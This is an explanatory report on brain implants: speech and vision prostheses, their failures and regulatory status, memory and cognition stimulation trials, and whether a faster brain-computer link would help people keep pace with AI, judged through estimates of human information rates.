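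Attempting to speak is tiring for someone with failing muscles, so some researchers have tried to decode words that people only say to themselves. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports recordings from four participants whose imagined sentences a computer could decode in real time. The activity closely resembled that of attempted speech but differed in one component, which the researchers call "motor intent". They also detected some inner speech they had not asked for while participants counted or recalled a sequence, and they demonstrated ways to keep a decoder from picking up inner speech by accident. They decoded language in the motor cortex that was already close to its spoken form, so the result does not extend to thoughts that a person has not put into words.

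In its own speech trial, VOICE, Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute. In September 2026, one participant told his wife "I love you" in a reconstruction of his voice, according to Tesla Mag. The demonstration gives no measure of speed or accuracy.

### Less invasive and longer-lasting designs

Three other American companies are working on the trade-off between detail and risk. Synchron's Stentrode avoids open surgery, but its users in Chetty and colleagues' study issued only one command.

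Precision Neuroscience makes a film with 1,024 electrodes that rests on the surface of the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the film in April 2025. Surgeons can use it for up to 30 days to map brain activity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience*. The clearance does not cover a permanent implant for someone with paralysis, but it brings the company revenue, as well as recordings it can use to train decoders.

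Paradromics wants to make electrodes that last inside the cortex and still record detailed signals. On its *Clinical Study* page, the company presents four years of recordings from two sheep, with a gap of about 200 days while its staff worked on other animals. These are the company's own figures, and a long-lasting signal in a sheep is only indirect evidence about what a person could do with the implant.

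### Sending signals into the brain

The speech systems read brain activity but give the user no feedback through stimulation, as the 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out. Implants for sight and hearing stimulate the nervous system instead, and their results are much cruder.

In most visual prostheses, a camera on a pair of glasses films the scene and a processor reduces it to a coarse pattern. Electrodes then stimulate either the retina or the visual cortex at the back of the brain. A working electrode produces at best a small spot of light, called a phosphene, so the user sees a scatter of spots rather than the camera's picture and has to work out from them where a door or a cup might be.

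Retinal implants depend on a working optic nerve and some surviving cells in the retina. The Argus II, which the FDA approved in 2013, had 60 electrodes. Users could often find a doorway or a bright window, and some could read very large letters slowly. PRIMA, a newer chip for people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration, has 378 light-sensitive elements. In a European trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could use it with electronic zoom to read noticeably smaller letters than before.

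Cortical implants bypass the eye and the optic nerve, so they could help people whom retinal chips cannot. In a Spanish experiment published in 2021, a blind woman lived for six months with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex. She saw spots of light, called phosphenes, and could identify some letters. A single phone icon contains thousands of pixels, far more than the points any of these devices can stimulate. Adding electrodes has limited benefit because current spreads through the tissue and neighbouring spots can merge.

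No person has yet received Blindsight, Neuralink's vision implant. The company's *Clinical Trials* page lists a vision trial as "upcoming" and describes the progress so far as an implant in a blind cat. In September 2024 the FDA gave Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not permit anyone to use the device.

Restoring hearing is further along, but cochlear implants need a working auditory nerve. For people without one, surgeons can place electrodes on the brainstem, where the nerve would have ended. People's Daily's *中国初の埋め込み型聴覚神経インターフェース製品が正式承認* (2026) reports that China's regulator approved the country's first such device on 20 October 2026. People with brainstem implants usually hear less clearly than people with cochlear implants, and many also rely on lip-reading.

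### What goes wrong

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost the use of most of his electrodes within weeks of his operation in January 2024, when the threads slipped out of the brain tissue. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80 to 85 percent stopped working. Neuralink changed the way it processed Arbaugh's signals and reported that his performance improved. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second participant's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals. The company says that after it made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, though this counts people, not working electrodes.

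Arbaugh's recovery shows that controlling a cursor takes little information. A decoder only has to estimate a direction, a speed and a click, which it can do from a modest sample of neurons. Losing most of its electrodes would do more harm to a device that had to exchange more complex information.

Even electrodes that stay in place can lose their signal as scar-like tissue builds up around them. In People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*, Wang Yujing, a product director at the Chinese company Neuracle, lists brain tissue's long-term response among the main problems of electrodes in the cortex. Paradromics says that the working life of the Utah array, the design used for most of the academic results, varies widely. Both companies sell or develop alternatives, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but university researchers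 also report that signals shift over time. Daniel Rubin, who co-wrote the typing study, compared the implant to a musical instrument that needs tuning every day. Card and colleagues reduced this burden with software that kept recalibrating the speech decoder in the background.

The surgery is substantial. For the speech implant, surgeons opened a 5-by-5-centimetre window in the man's skull and operated for five hours. He went home three days later and had no serious complications related to the study. Wires run through his scalp to the computer, whereas Neuralink's implant is wireless and lies entirely under the skin. The man kept the top score on a short cognitive screening test throughout the eight months of the first study. That is mildly reassuring about the cognitive decline Bostrom feared, though such a test can miss subtle losses.

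When Neuralink had 21 participants, it said its device had caused no serious adverse events. With a group that small, the true rate of serious complications could still be as high as 13 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the result is too little evidence to reassure a healthy buyer.

Users also depend on the company that made their implant. Second Sight, which made the Argus II, stopped producing it in 2019, and some people later struggled to get failing devices repaired.

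### What regulators have allowed

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, which the company describes as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is meant to produce the evidence a company needs when it applies to sell a device. Neuralink's earlier trials were feasibility studies, which test whether an implant is safe and practical enough to develop further.

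The LINK trial will admit American adults severely paralysed by ALS. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), participants must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable carer, and should expect to take part for about 24 months. The trial will test whether they can control digital devices by thought, whether this makes them more independent in daily life, and whether the system stays safe and reliable. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) that Neuralink's announcement omitted the number of participants and the trial's end date.

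The permission does not let Neuralink sell the implant or doctors prescribe it, and it does not mean that the FDA has found the device effective. If the trial succeeds, Neuralink must still apply for premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk devices, and the review may take another 12 to 18 months. Approval based on LINK would cover a medical use in severely paralysed people, and the trial will not test whether the implant benefits people who can use their hands.

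China has moved faster, and its regulator approved NEO, an implant that Neuracle developed with Tsinghua University, in March 2026. In July, China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a patient in Shanghai had become the first to receive the commercial version. The coin-sized implant detects the intention to grasp, and an air-driven glove closes the hand. NEO is for people aged 18 to 60 with a spinal cord injury in the neck who can still move their upper arms to some extent but cannot grasp. According to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026), their injury must be more than a year old and their condition stable for at least six months.

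NEO's electrodes lie outside the dura and never touch brain tissue, although Chinese media call it the world's first approved "invasive" BCI. It records less detail than the N1 and performs a much simpler task. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, relaying the state agency Xinhua, reports 36 procedures before approval, 32 of them in a multi-hospital trial. All the patients reportedly improved their grasp to some degree, and some regained functions without the glove. The patients also did a lot of rehabilitation exercise, which may explain part of that recovery.

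Another Chinese company, NeuroXess, has an implant whose electrodes go beneath the dura. In July, Qi (2026) reported in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* that the regulator had accepted the implant for faster review but had not approved it.

### What the implants leave to the user

All of these devices transmit information between a person and the outside world. The N1 transmits intended movements, speech implants transmit words, and visual prostheses transmit a rough impression of a scene. The language models in a speech decoder come closest to contributing thought, since they fill in what the neural signal leaves unclear. But they are meant to recover the sentence the user intended, so even a cleverer sentence would be an error. The man in Card and colleagues' studies kept his job because the implant let him tell people what he knew again.

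Even the best speech implant, at 56 words a minute, would be about as fast for a healthy person as competent typing and much slower than ordinary talk. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once it has shown the technology is safe. Neuralink's trials so far have tested whether people can control devices and communicate. Only a separate group of experimental implants, which stimulate regions involved in memory, is meant to improve thinking itself.

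## Has a brain implant ever improved thinking or memory?

Brain implants have improved memory and thinking in small experiments with patients. Researchers stimulated the brain while people studied and raised their memory test scores by roughly 10 to 37 percent. Five people with brain injuries also became faster at a test of mental flexibility. Other experiments with similar methods made memory worse. None of the studies enrolled healthy volunteers.

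Nearly all the memory results come from people with severe epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons temporarily place electrodes in these patients' brains to find where the seizures begin, and some patients agree to take memory tests during that time. Researchers can therefore stimulate a human brain without asking anyone to have surgery just for research. But doctors choose the electrode positions on medical grounds, the sessions are short, and many people with epilepsy already have some memory impairment.

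### Conflicting results from fixed stimulation

In 2012, Nanthia Suthana and colleagues stimulated the entorhinal cortex of seven patients. This region passes information to the hippocampus, a deep brain structure essential for forming new memories of events. The patients learned their way around a virtual environment, and they later remembered locations better if they had learned them during stimulation. *Neuroprosthetics*, a review of the field, contrasts this result with a 2016 study by Joshua Jacobs and colleagues, who tried to repeat it and found that stimulation in and around the hippocampus made their patients worse at both navigation and recalling words.

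Other results are just as mixed. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists, among others, six studies that found impairment and five that found improvement, though one of those five found only a trend. All six impairments followed stimulation of the hippocampus or the tissue around it, while three of the improvements followed stimulation of the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals out of the hippocampus. But *Direct Stimulation of Human Hippocampus During Verbal Associative Encoding* (Jun, Kim and Chung, 2019) reported that stimulating the hippocampus itself helped patients remember pairs of words.

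Small differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Titiz, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity*, also stimulated the entorhinal area, using short bursts of weak current through electrodes a tenth of a millimetre wide. Their 13 patients became better at a task that involved recognising people. Timing also matters. *Principled Approaches to Direct Brain Stimulation for Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulation did more harm during the pause between studying and recalling a list than during either activity.

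### Stimulating only when memory is about to fail

In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) used each patient's own brain activity to time the stimulation. Engineers call this a closed-loop system, whereas an open-loop system follows a fixed schedule. The 25 participants, all with epilepsy, studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic to stop them from repeating the last few words, and then recalled as many of the nouns as they could.

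For at least three sessions, the electrodes only recorded. The researchers used these recordings to fit a formula for each patient that estimates, from brain activity while a word is on the screen, the probability p that the patient will recall it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x lists the strength of the activity at each electrode and each of several frequencies. The weights w reflect how strongly each measurement predicts recall, and b is a constant. In later sessions, a computer calculated p for every word as the patient studied it. If p was below 0.5, meaning the patient would probably forget the word, the computer triggered half a second of current. On comparison lists, it calculated p but sent no current, so the researchers could compare recall of these low-p words with and without stimulation.

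Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients 15 percent more likely to recall a word. They normally recalled about three words out of 12, so a 15 percent gain on every word would add about half a word per list. If the stimulation did nothing, a result this strong would turn up about one time in fifty. Stimulating other regions had no reliable effect. *Electrical Stimulation Modulates High γ Activity and Human Memory Performance*, which compared four regions in 22 patients, also found that stimulating the lateral temporal cortex improved memory.

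The formula predicted recall only weakly. Given one word that a patient later recalled and one that the patient forgot, it rated the recalled word higher 61 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. Better predictions might therefore produce a larger benefit.

A larger study by Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023), *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, analysed 47 patients, 14 of whom had also contributed data to the 2018 paper. A labelling error had scrambled the training data for 13 patients, who became an accidental control group because their stimulation came at moments unrelated to how well they were forming memories. In the 34 patients whose systems worked as intended, recall was 10.4 percent higher on lists with stimulation than on lists without it. In the control group it was 3.4 percent lower, which could easily be chance.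 These results fit the idea that timing matters but do not establish it, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.08).

Location seemed to matter more. The researchers divided the correctly timed stimulation sites into three groups by their distance from white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. Recall rose by 28 percent with stimulation at the nearest sites and by only about 1 percent at the others. If this result holds up, surgeons could aim for the best sites, and a purpose-built implant could do better than the average result suggests. But the researchers were grouping electrodes that doctors had already placed for other reasons, so the next test would be to choose sites near white matter in advance for new patients. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory* (2026) continues this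 work by mapping the pathways that run through each stimulation site.

Michael Kahana, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania and an author of both papers, also led a 2023 study of epilepsy patients who had suffered a traumatic brain injury. The same kind of stimulation improved their recall of words by an average of 19 percent, according to Moser in *AI-guided Brain Stimulation Aids Memory in Traumatic Brain Injury*. Physician's Weekly describes these patients as a subgroup the researchers selected afterwards from a larger cohort. The study therefore extends the finding to people with brain injuries but does not independently replicate it. Co-author Ramon Diaz-Arrastia told Medical Xpress (2023) that "these are still early days in the field" and that patients would eventually need a self-contained implant. Penn Almanac describes a project by Kahana's team to build a prototype.

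### A model that drives part of the hippocampus

A hippocampal memory prosthesis carries signals from one part of the brain to another, unlike the implants in the previous section, which carry them between the brain and the outside world. According to *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, the aim is to bypass a damaged region by recording the signals that enter it and delivering the signals it should have sent on.

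The version that researchers have tried in people works between two parts of the hippocampus, called CA3 and CA1. CA3 normally sends signals to CA1, which passes the result to other regions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine electrodes record the spikes of individual neurons in both areas while a patient does a memory task with pictures.
2. Engineers fit a model that predicts the spikes in CA1 from the spikes that have just occurred in CA3. The model is nonlinear, which means that two CA3 spikes close together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.
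3. In a later session, a computer feeds live CA3 activity into the model and calculates the firing pattern that CA1 should produce if the patient is to remember the picture.
4. While the patient looks at the picture, the computer sends small pulses of current to the CA1 electrodes in that pattern for four seconds.

The model learns only how one patient's CA3 activity relates to the same patient's CA1 activity. It contains no description of the picture, so the engineers do not have to work out how the brain represents a house or a dog. In practice, this avoids part of the translation problem that Bostrom raised, but the device only strengthens a memory that the brain is already forming.

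Hampson, Song and colleagues first tested this system in epilepsy patients. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), they reported that stimulation improved short-term memory by 37 percent during the task and retention in a later test by 35 percent, compared with trials in which the same patients received no stimulation. Random patterns of current did not help, which suggests that the benefit depended on the pattern and not just the current. In *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center called the experiment a pilot study and said that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it.

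A later study from the same team, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022), analysed 25 epilepsy patients from the same pool, more than three times as many as the earlier study. At least 15 minutes after seeing the pictures, the patients rated how familiar those pictures and others looked. Some patients received stimulation from the live model, others received a simpler kind that replays a fixed pattern for each category of picture, and a few received both.

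| Patients' memory before surgery | Correct without stimulation | Correct with stimulation | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired (12 people) | 61.9% | 75.5% | 22.0% |
| Normal (12 people) | 76.1% | 83.0% | 9.1% |

The people with normal memory were the closest to healthy users in these studies. Their memory improved less than half as much as the impaired group's. With the live model alone, the gain was 14.5 percent, but only six of them tried that version. The figures for the fixed patterns somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers left out pictures of buildings after finding that stimulation consistently made patients worse at remembering them.

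In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic … of stimulus features and categories*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) examined the fixed patterns more closely in 14 patients. For each patient, they derived separate patterns for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, to strengthen memories of particular content. They compared trials with and without stimulation for 67 combinations of patient and category. Memory improved significantly in nine, worsened in five and did not change detectably in the rest. Of the patients with electrodes on both sides of the brain, five of the six with impaired memory improved in at least one category, while none of the four with intact memory improved in any.

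The fixed patterns were also less specific than the team had hoped. Mismatched patterns, such as the "tool" pattern used while the patient looked at a plant, significantly improved memory in seven combinations and worsened it in nine. A pattern that really stood for "tool" should not have helped with a plant. The researchers had only a handful of trials for each combination and put the study's statistical power at about 10 percent, so it would miss a real effect of the expected size about nine times out of ten. The lack of improvement in four people with intact memory is therefore weak evidence that the method cannot help such people. The 2022 result, which suggested that it can, is also weak evidence.

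One collaboration produced all three papers, and 12 of the 14 patients in the 2024 paper also appear in the 2022 paper, so the results are not three independent successes. One of these patients is classified as having normal memory in the 2022 paper and a mild impairment in the 2024 paper, which shows how uncertain the dividing line can be. Two reviews suggest that the field is still at an early stage. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) calls current approaches to memory prostheses "still largely exploratory" because scientists do not fully understand how human memory works. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) argues that engineers will have to design better electrodes, computing chips and control hardware together before such a device can work quickly and reliably enough.

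### Faster thinking after a brain injury

The best evidence about thinking, as opposed to memory, comes from a small trial led by the neurologist Nicholas Schiff. People who survive a moderate or severe brain injury often struggle for years to concentrate and stay on task. According to the theory behind the trial, described in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2025), the injury cuts off some of the input to circuits linking the front of the brain with deeper structures, and those circuits become underactive. Schiff's team hoped to reactivate them by stimulating the central lateral nucleus, part of the thalamus, which relays signals around the brain.

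The trial used part B of the trail-making test, in which a person draws a line through scattered numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as fast as possible. The team decided beforehand that an improvement of 10 percent would count as success. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury* (2023) reports that surgeons implanted electrodes in six people, five of whom completed the study. All five passed the threshold, improving by 15 to 52 percent.

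These figures compare each person with their own earlier score, so practice and the expectation of benefit may account for some of the gain. The researchers planned to check this by secretly switching off half the devices, but according to Stanford Medicine (2023), two patients refused to risk losing the stimulation. Of the three who took part, one was randomly assigned to have the device turned off, and after three weeks that person was 34 percent slower on the test. This supports a real effect, but it is only one case. The refusals suggest that the patients valued the treatment. Some also reported less fatigue and could get through the day without a nap.

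### Mental costs in Parkinson's disease

Deep brain stimulation has a much longer record in Parkinson's disease, where it can impair some kinds of thinking. Surgeons often place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps regulate movement. After the operation, many patients produce fewer words in tasks such as naming as many animals as they can in a minute. This is the loss of verbal fluency that Bostrom mentioned.

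The current may not be the only cause. The electrode passes through healthy tissue, the disease continues to progress, and doctors often change medication after surgery. If a loss remains when the stimulator is off, the current alone cannot explain it. Patients may reasonably accept slightly less fluent speech in return for steadier hands, but a healthy person without a tremor would not get that benefit.

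### Why a patient's gain may not carry over

A low starting point makes improvement easier. In Roeder and colleagues' 2022 study, stimulation added 13.6 percentage points for people with impaired memory and 6.9 for people with normal memory. Because these are percentage points, the difference isn't just a result of dividing by a lower starting score. Schiff's treatment depends even more on the injury, since it aims to revive circuits that have lost their usual input, and there may be little to revive in someone whose circuits still receive it.

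Closed-loop stimulation has a related limit. Ezzyat and colleagues expected the current to work by disrupting poor brain states, so a person who is seldom in one would have less to gain. The formula's standard for good memory also comes from the patient's own successes, as does the hippocampal model's. Both methods can help a brain reach its best performance more often, but their training data contain no examples of anything better.

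Improving one ability may also weaken another. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, the researcher Anders Sandberg responded to the common objection that if an enhancement were a good idea, evolution would already have made it. He said that evolution favours having many grandchildren, not a good life by modern standards, and that some old constraints have gone. For example, the brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which mattered more when food was scarce. On this view, an enhancement is most plausible when someone can explain why evolution did not supply it. He thought trying to eliminate sleep would be very risky, because animals that stay awake for weeks die and nobody fully understands why. Memory may involve hidden trade-offs too, because forgetting clears away trivial details. An implant that strengthened every memory might make the important ones harder to find.

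The tests are also narrow. They measure how many nouns a person recalls after doing a few sums, which pictures look familiar an hour later, or how quickly someone joins numbers and letters. A person who did slightly better on all three might not be any better at learning a language or finding the flaw in an argument. The memory experiments lasted only as long as the patients' temporary electrodes stayed in, so they cannot show whether the benefit would last for years or whether the brain would adapt and cancel it out.

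Finally, the benefit has to justify the surgery. Remembering half a word more per list could matter to someone whose memory is failing, if the gain carried over to daily life, but a healthy person could just write down all 12 words. Sandberg thought consumer implants in general would have to offer something people really want and "can't get any other way". He added that anyone who wanted a newer model would have to go back to hospital to have the old one removed.

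### When treatment becomes enhancement

Even so, a treatment for memory loss could become an enhancement without anyone setting out to build one. Memory varies continuously from person to person and usually declines with age, so the line between impaired and normal memory is partly a convention. If a regulator approved an implant for serious memory loss, doctors might then offer it to people with milder problems, and later to healthy older people who wanted the memory they had at thirty. In the United States, doctors are allowed to use an approved device for purposes the regulator has not reviewed. Similarly, some healthy students take stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention disorders.

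The results in patients with normal memory give this reply some support. If the 9 percent gain is real, the device has already raised some people above their usual level, although they had epilepsy. Sandberg saw no basic philosophical difference between improving the mind with an electrode, a drug or a piano lesson. None of them instantly lets a person play the piano, he said, but all of them might make it easier to learn. In a survey he described, students were very willing to enhance their attention and rote memory, but only 9 percent would have enhanced their kindness. This suggests that people would be willing to use a safe, effective memory device.

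A doctor, however, has to weigh the same operation differently for each person. Someone who cannot hold down a job after a brain injury may reasonably accept a risk of bleeding or infection for an uncertain benefit. A healthy volunteer has more to lose and less to gain, so consent alone does not justify the operation. The volunteer would also need someone to maintain the device for decades and might come to depend on it, as the two patients who refused to have theirs switched off may have done. Gordon and Seth (2024) also raise concerns about privacy, autonomy and inequality in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, and ask whether such devices would change who their users are.

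Sandberg worried less about inequality, because the price of devices usually falls. He thought that people with below-average intelligence would gain most from enhancement, since they suffer most from avoidable mistakes, while clever people might gain little unless they cared about solving deep problems. Helping those who gain most would be a humane use of the technology, and the patient studies also suggest that people who start lower gain more. But to keep up with AI, an implant would have to take people who already think well far beyond what any human brain has done.

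## How much would a faster connection to a computer add?

Musk's plan is to use an implant to speed up the brain's connection to a computer, which does not require improving the brain itself. He believes that people have far more in their heads than they can get out by typing or talking. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* that for an AI that communicates at terabits per second, talking to a person who communicates at bits per second would be "like talking to a tree". He added that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day.

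### Counting bits

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among eight such options takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a choice among N options takes log2(N) bits. When a person selects targets on a grid with a cursor, researchers commonly work out the bit rate like this:

bit rate = log2(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time in seconds

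N is the number of targets on the grid. The formula counts one of them as a delete key, which leaves N − 1 that carry information. It subtracts wrong selections from right ones because the user must make a correct selection to undo each mistake. Suppose a grid has 900 targets and a user makes 60 right selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute. Log2(899) is about 9.81, and (60 − 3) / 60 is 0.95, so the rate is about 9.3 bits per second. That is about what Neuralink reports for its best users and for able-bodied people with a mouse. With 36 targets, the same numbers of right and wrong selections would give about 4.9 bits per second.

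Another common measure accounts for how far the cursor has to travel. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces it to Fitts, who expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and divided it by the time the movement took. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports throughput of this kind as 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse and less than 0.5 for the BCI. Neuralink gives a much higher figure for a mouse, 8 to 10 bits per second, so a bit rate from one test is a poor guide to a bit rate from another.

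Text needs a different calculation because some letters are much more likely than others. Anyone who has read "the next let" can guess what follows, so the remaining letters carry almost no information. Ordinary English averages about one bit per character. With five characters to a word, typing at 40 words a minute gives 40 × 5 / 60, or about 3 bits per second, and reading at 240 words a minute gives about 20 bits per second.

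These figures depend heavily on how much the receiver can predict. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts English at 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, compared with 4.7 if all 26 letters were equally likely. At 4.7 bits, the same typing would count as 16 bits per second and the same reading as 94. Estimates for speech vary for a similar reason. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite 39 bits per second across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) arrives at only 13 for conversational English, because it uses a language model to estimate how surprising each word is to someone who has followed the conversation, and context reduces the information needed to identify the next word.

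A bit rate also doesn't measure how much a message matters. If an AI proposes a detailed plan and its user answers "yes", the answer carries at most one bit, but it may start weeks of work.

Musk's daily average is about right, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Someone who talks for two hours a day at 160 words a minute produces 19,200 words, or roughly 96,000 bits. That averages 1.1 bits per second over the 86,400 seconds in a day. The average is low mainly because the person says nothing for the other 22 hours, and a faster connection would not change that.

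### The dispute over ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements from most of a century in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They counted only differences that matter to the task, so in typing, which key is pressed counts but how hard it is pressed does not. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits (log2 of 1,000).

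| Activity | Bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
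| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The values differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" gives only the rough scale. Some of the spread comes from differences in how the information is coded. For example, the figure for speech is the one that leaves out most of the context.

The Rubik's cube bears most directly on Musk's claim, because it separates taking in information from moving the hands. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so a player who memorises one has taken in about 65 bits. A recent record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded in about 7.3 seconds. If slow hands were the main limit, players would need far longer to turn the cube than to memorise it. Zheng and Meister considered whether holding the arrangement in memory was slowing the players down. They pointed to competitors who memorise a pack of cards and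 must wait five minutes before recalling it, yet take in information at a similar rate.

The senses deliver far more. Zheng and Meister estimated that each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. The retina compresses this before sending it to the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, and under strong stimulation each can fire 50 times a second. At about 2 bits per spike, the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers obtained by recording from guinea-pig retinas and scaling up to the human eye. The New York Times (2024) puts high-definition video at about 5 million bits per second, so one eye sends the brain as much data as two to twenty such streams. Even the lower estimate is a million times the rate at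 which people act on what they see.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski disputed the 10-bit figure in a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). According to Xie and Alanwar, the two researchers accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but argue that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. A person who walks across a room while talking constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without choosing to. Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

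Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in high-capacity implants, tried to put a number on movement. In *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, the company imagines 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, and records them ten times a second:

14 × log2(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation repeats the mistake of counting 4.7 bits for every letter. It treats all positions as equally likely and each joint's position as independent of the other joints and of where it was a tenth of a second earlier. But an elbow cannot jump from straight to fully bent between two readings, and the hips, knees and ankles move together when a person walks. The true figure for these 14 joint groups at this resolution must therefore be lower. The calculation also leaves out finer movements, such as those of the fingers, which would add information, so it does not establish how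 much information movement carries.

The two sides are largely counting different things. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains this by returning to the Rubik's cube. A skilled player makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also involves gripping the cube, coordinating muscles and correcting by touch, but trained reflexes and the mechanics of the hand and the cube take care of these without any new decisions.

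Detailed movement signals matter a great deal to a paralysed person who wants to control a robotic arm smoothly. But someone working with an AI mostly asks, compares and decides, and neither side has shown that people can do these things much faster than 10 bits per second. Paradromics concedes that such a slow mind seems to undermine the hope of transcendence through BCIs, because that hope assumes that input and output hold people back.

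### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

Paradromics nevertheless claims in *Think Fast* that its Connexus implant achieved more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company says these rates are 10 to 20 times higher than BrainGate or Neuralink has demonstrated in clinical trials.

Paradromics took its measurements from sheep. Engineers played sequences of tones while the implant recorded from the auditory cortex, which processes sound. A decoder used the recordings to guess which tones the animal had heard. The engineers then calculated how much each guess reduced the uncertainty about what they had played. For instance, if there were 32 equally likely tones and the decoder never made a mistake, each tone would yield 5 bits, and 40 tones a second would yield 200 bits a second. Paradromics calls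 the benchmark SONIC and has invited other companies to use it.

For a demonstration, the company turned text into sound by assigning a sequence of five tones to each character. The decoder recovered the characters from the sheep's brain activity at about the speed of a skilled reader. This rate measures how fast the system can recover text that engineers chose and played to the sheep. It is not comparable to the rate in a cursor trial, which also depends on how fast a person can decide on a target and steer to it.

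The benchmark is still useful because it lets engineers use a known signal to check, before operating on a person, whether the electrodes, wireless link and decoder lose information. The result suggests that the hardware need not limit a speech implant, provided that it picks up speech commands in the motor cortex as clearly as it picks up sound in a sheep's auditory cortex. Paradromics cautions that benchmark results cannot be expected to carry over directly to other uses. The company also measured the rate using random subsets of its electrodes. The rate was still rising when it used all 420, so more electrodes would probably recover more of the signal.

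Jiang distinguishes three quantities that people often call bandwidth: the device's capacity to record or stimulate neural activity, the number of brain states a decoder can tell apart, and the amount of information a person can use, confirm and express. A device with a capacity of 200 bits per second cannot make its user produce 200 bits of decisions per second, just as faster broadband does not make anyone write emails faster.

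A high-capacity connection can still help a slow user. Brain activity is noisy, and the signal for any one intention is spread over many neurons, so a decoder may need an enormous amount of raw data to recover a few bits per second reliably. Jiang expects extra capacity to bring large gains at first, by reducing errors and bypassing damaged nerves, and much smaller gains once the speed of the user's own decisions becomes the limit.

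### What limits a person working with an AI

A person who works with an AI has to tell it what to do, take in its answer and think. Suppose she types a 50-word request at 40 words a minute, reads a 1,200-word answer at 240 words a minute and spends ten minutes judging it. The request takes 1 minute 15 seconds and the reading takes 5 minutes, so the whole exchange takes 16 minutes 15 seconds. An implant that transmitted the request instantly would save less than 8 percent of her time. Dictating the request at 160 words a minute would give her three-quarters of that saving without surgery.

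These times are only illustrative, but a more capable AI tends to reduce the share of time the user spends on output. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person whose robot predicts what she is likely to want, so the instruction "Siri: sip beer" is enough. If an AI can turn a sentence into a long report or a working program, the user can give shorter instructions but has more work to check.

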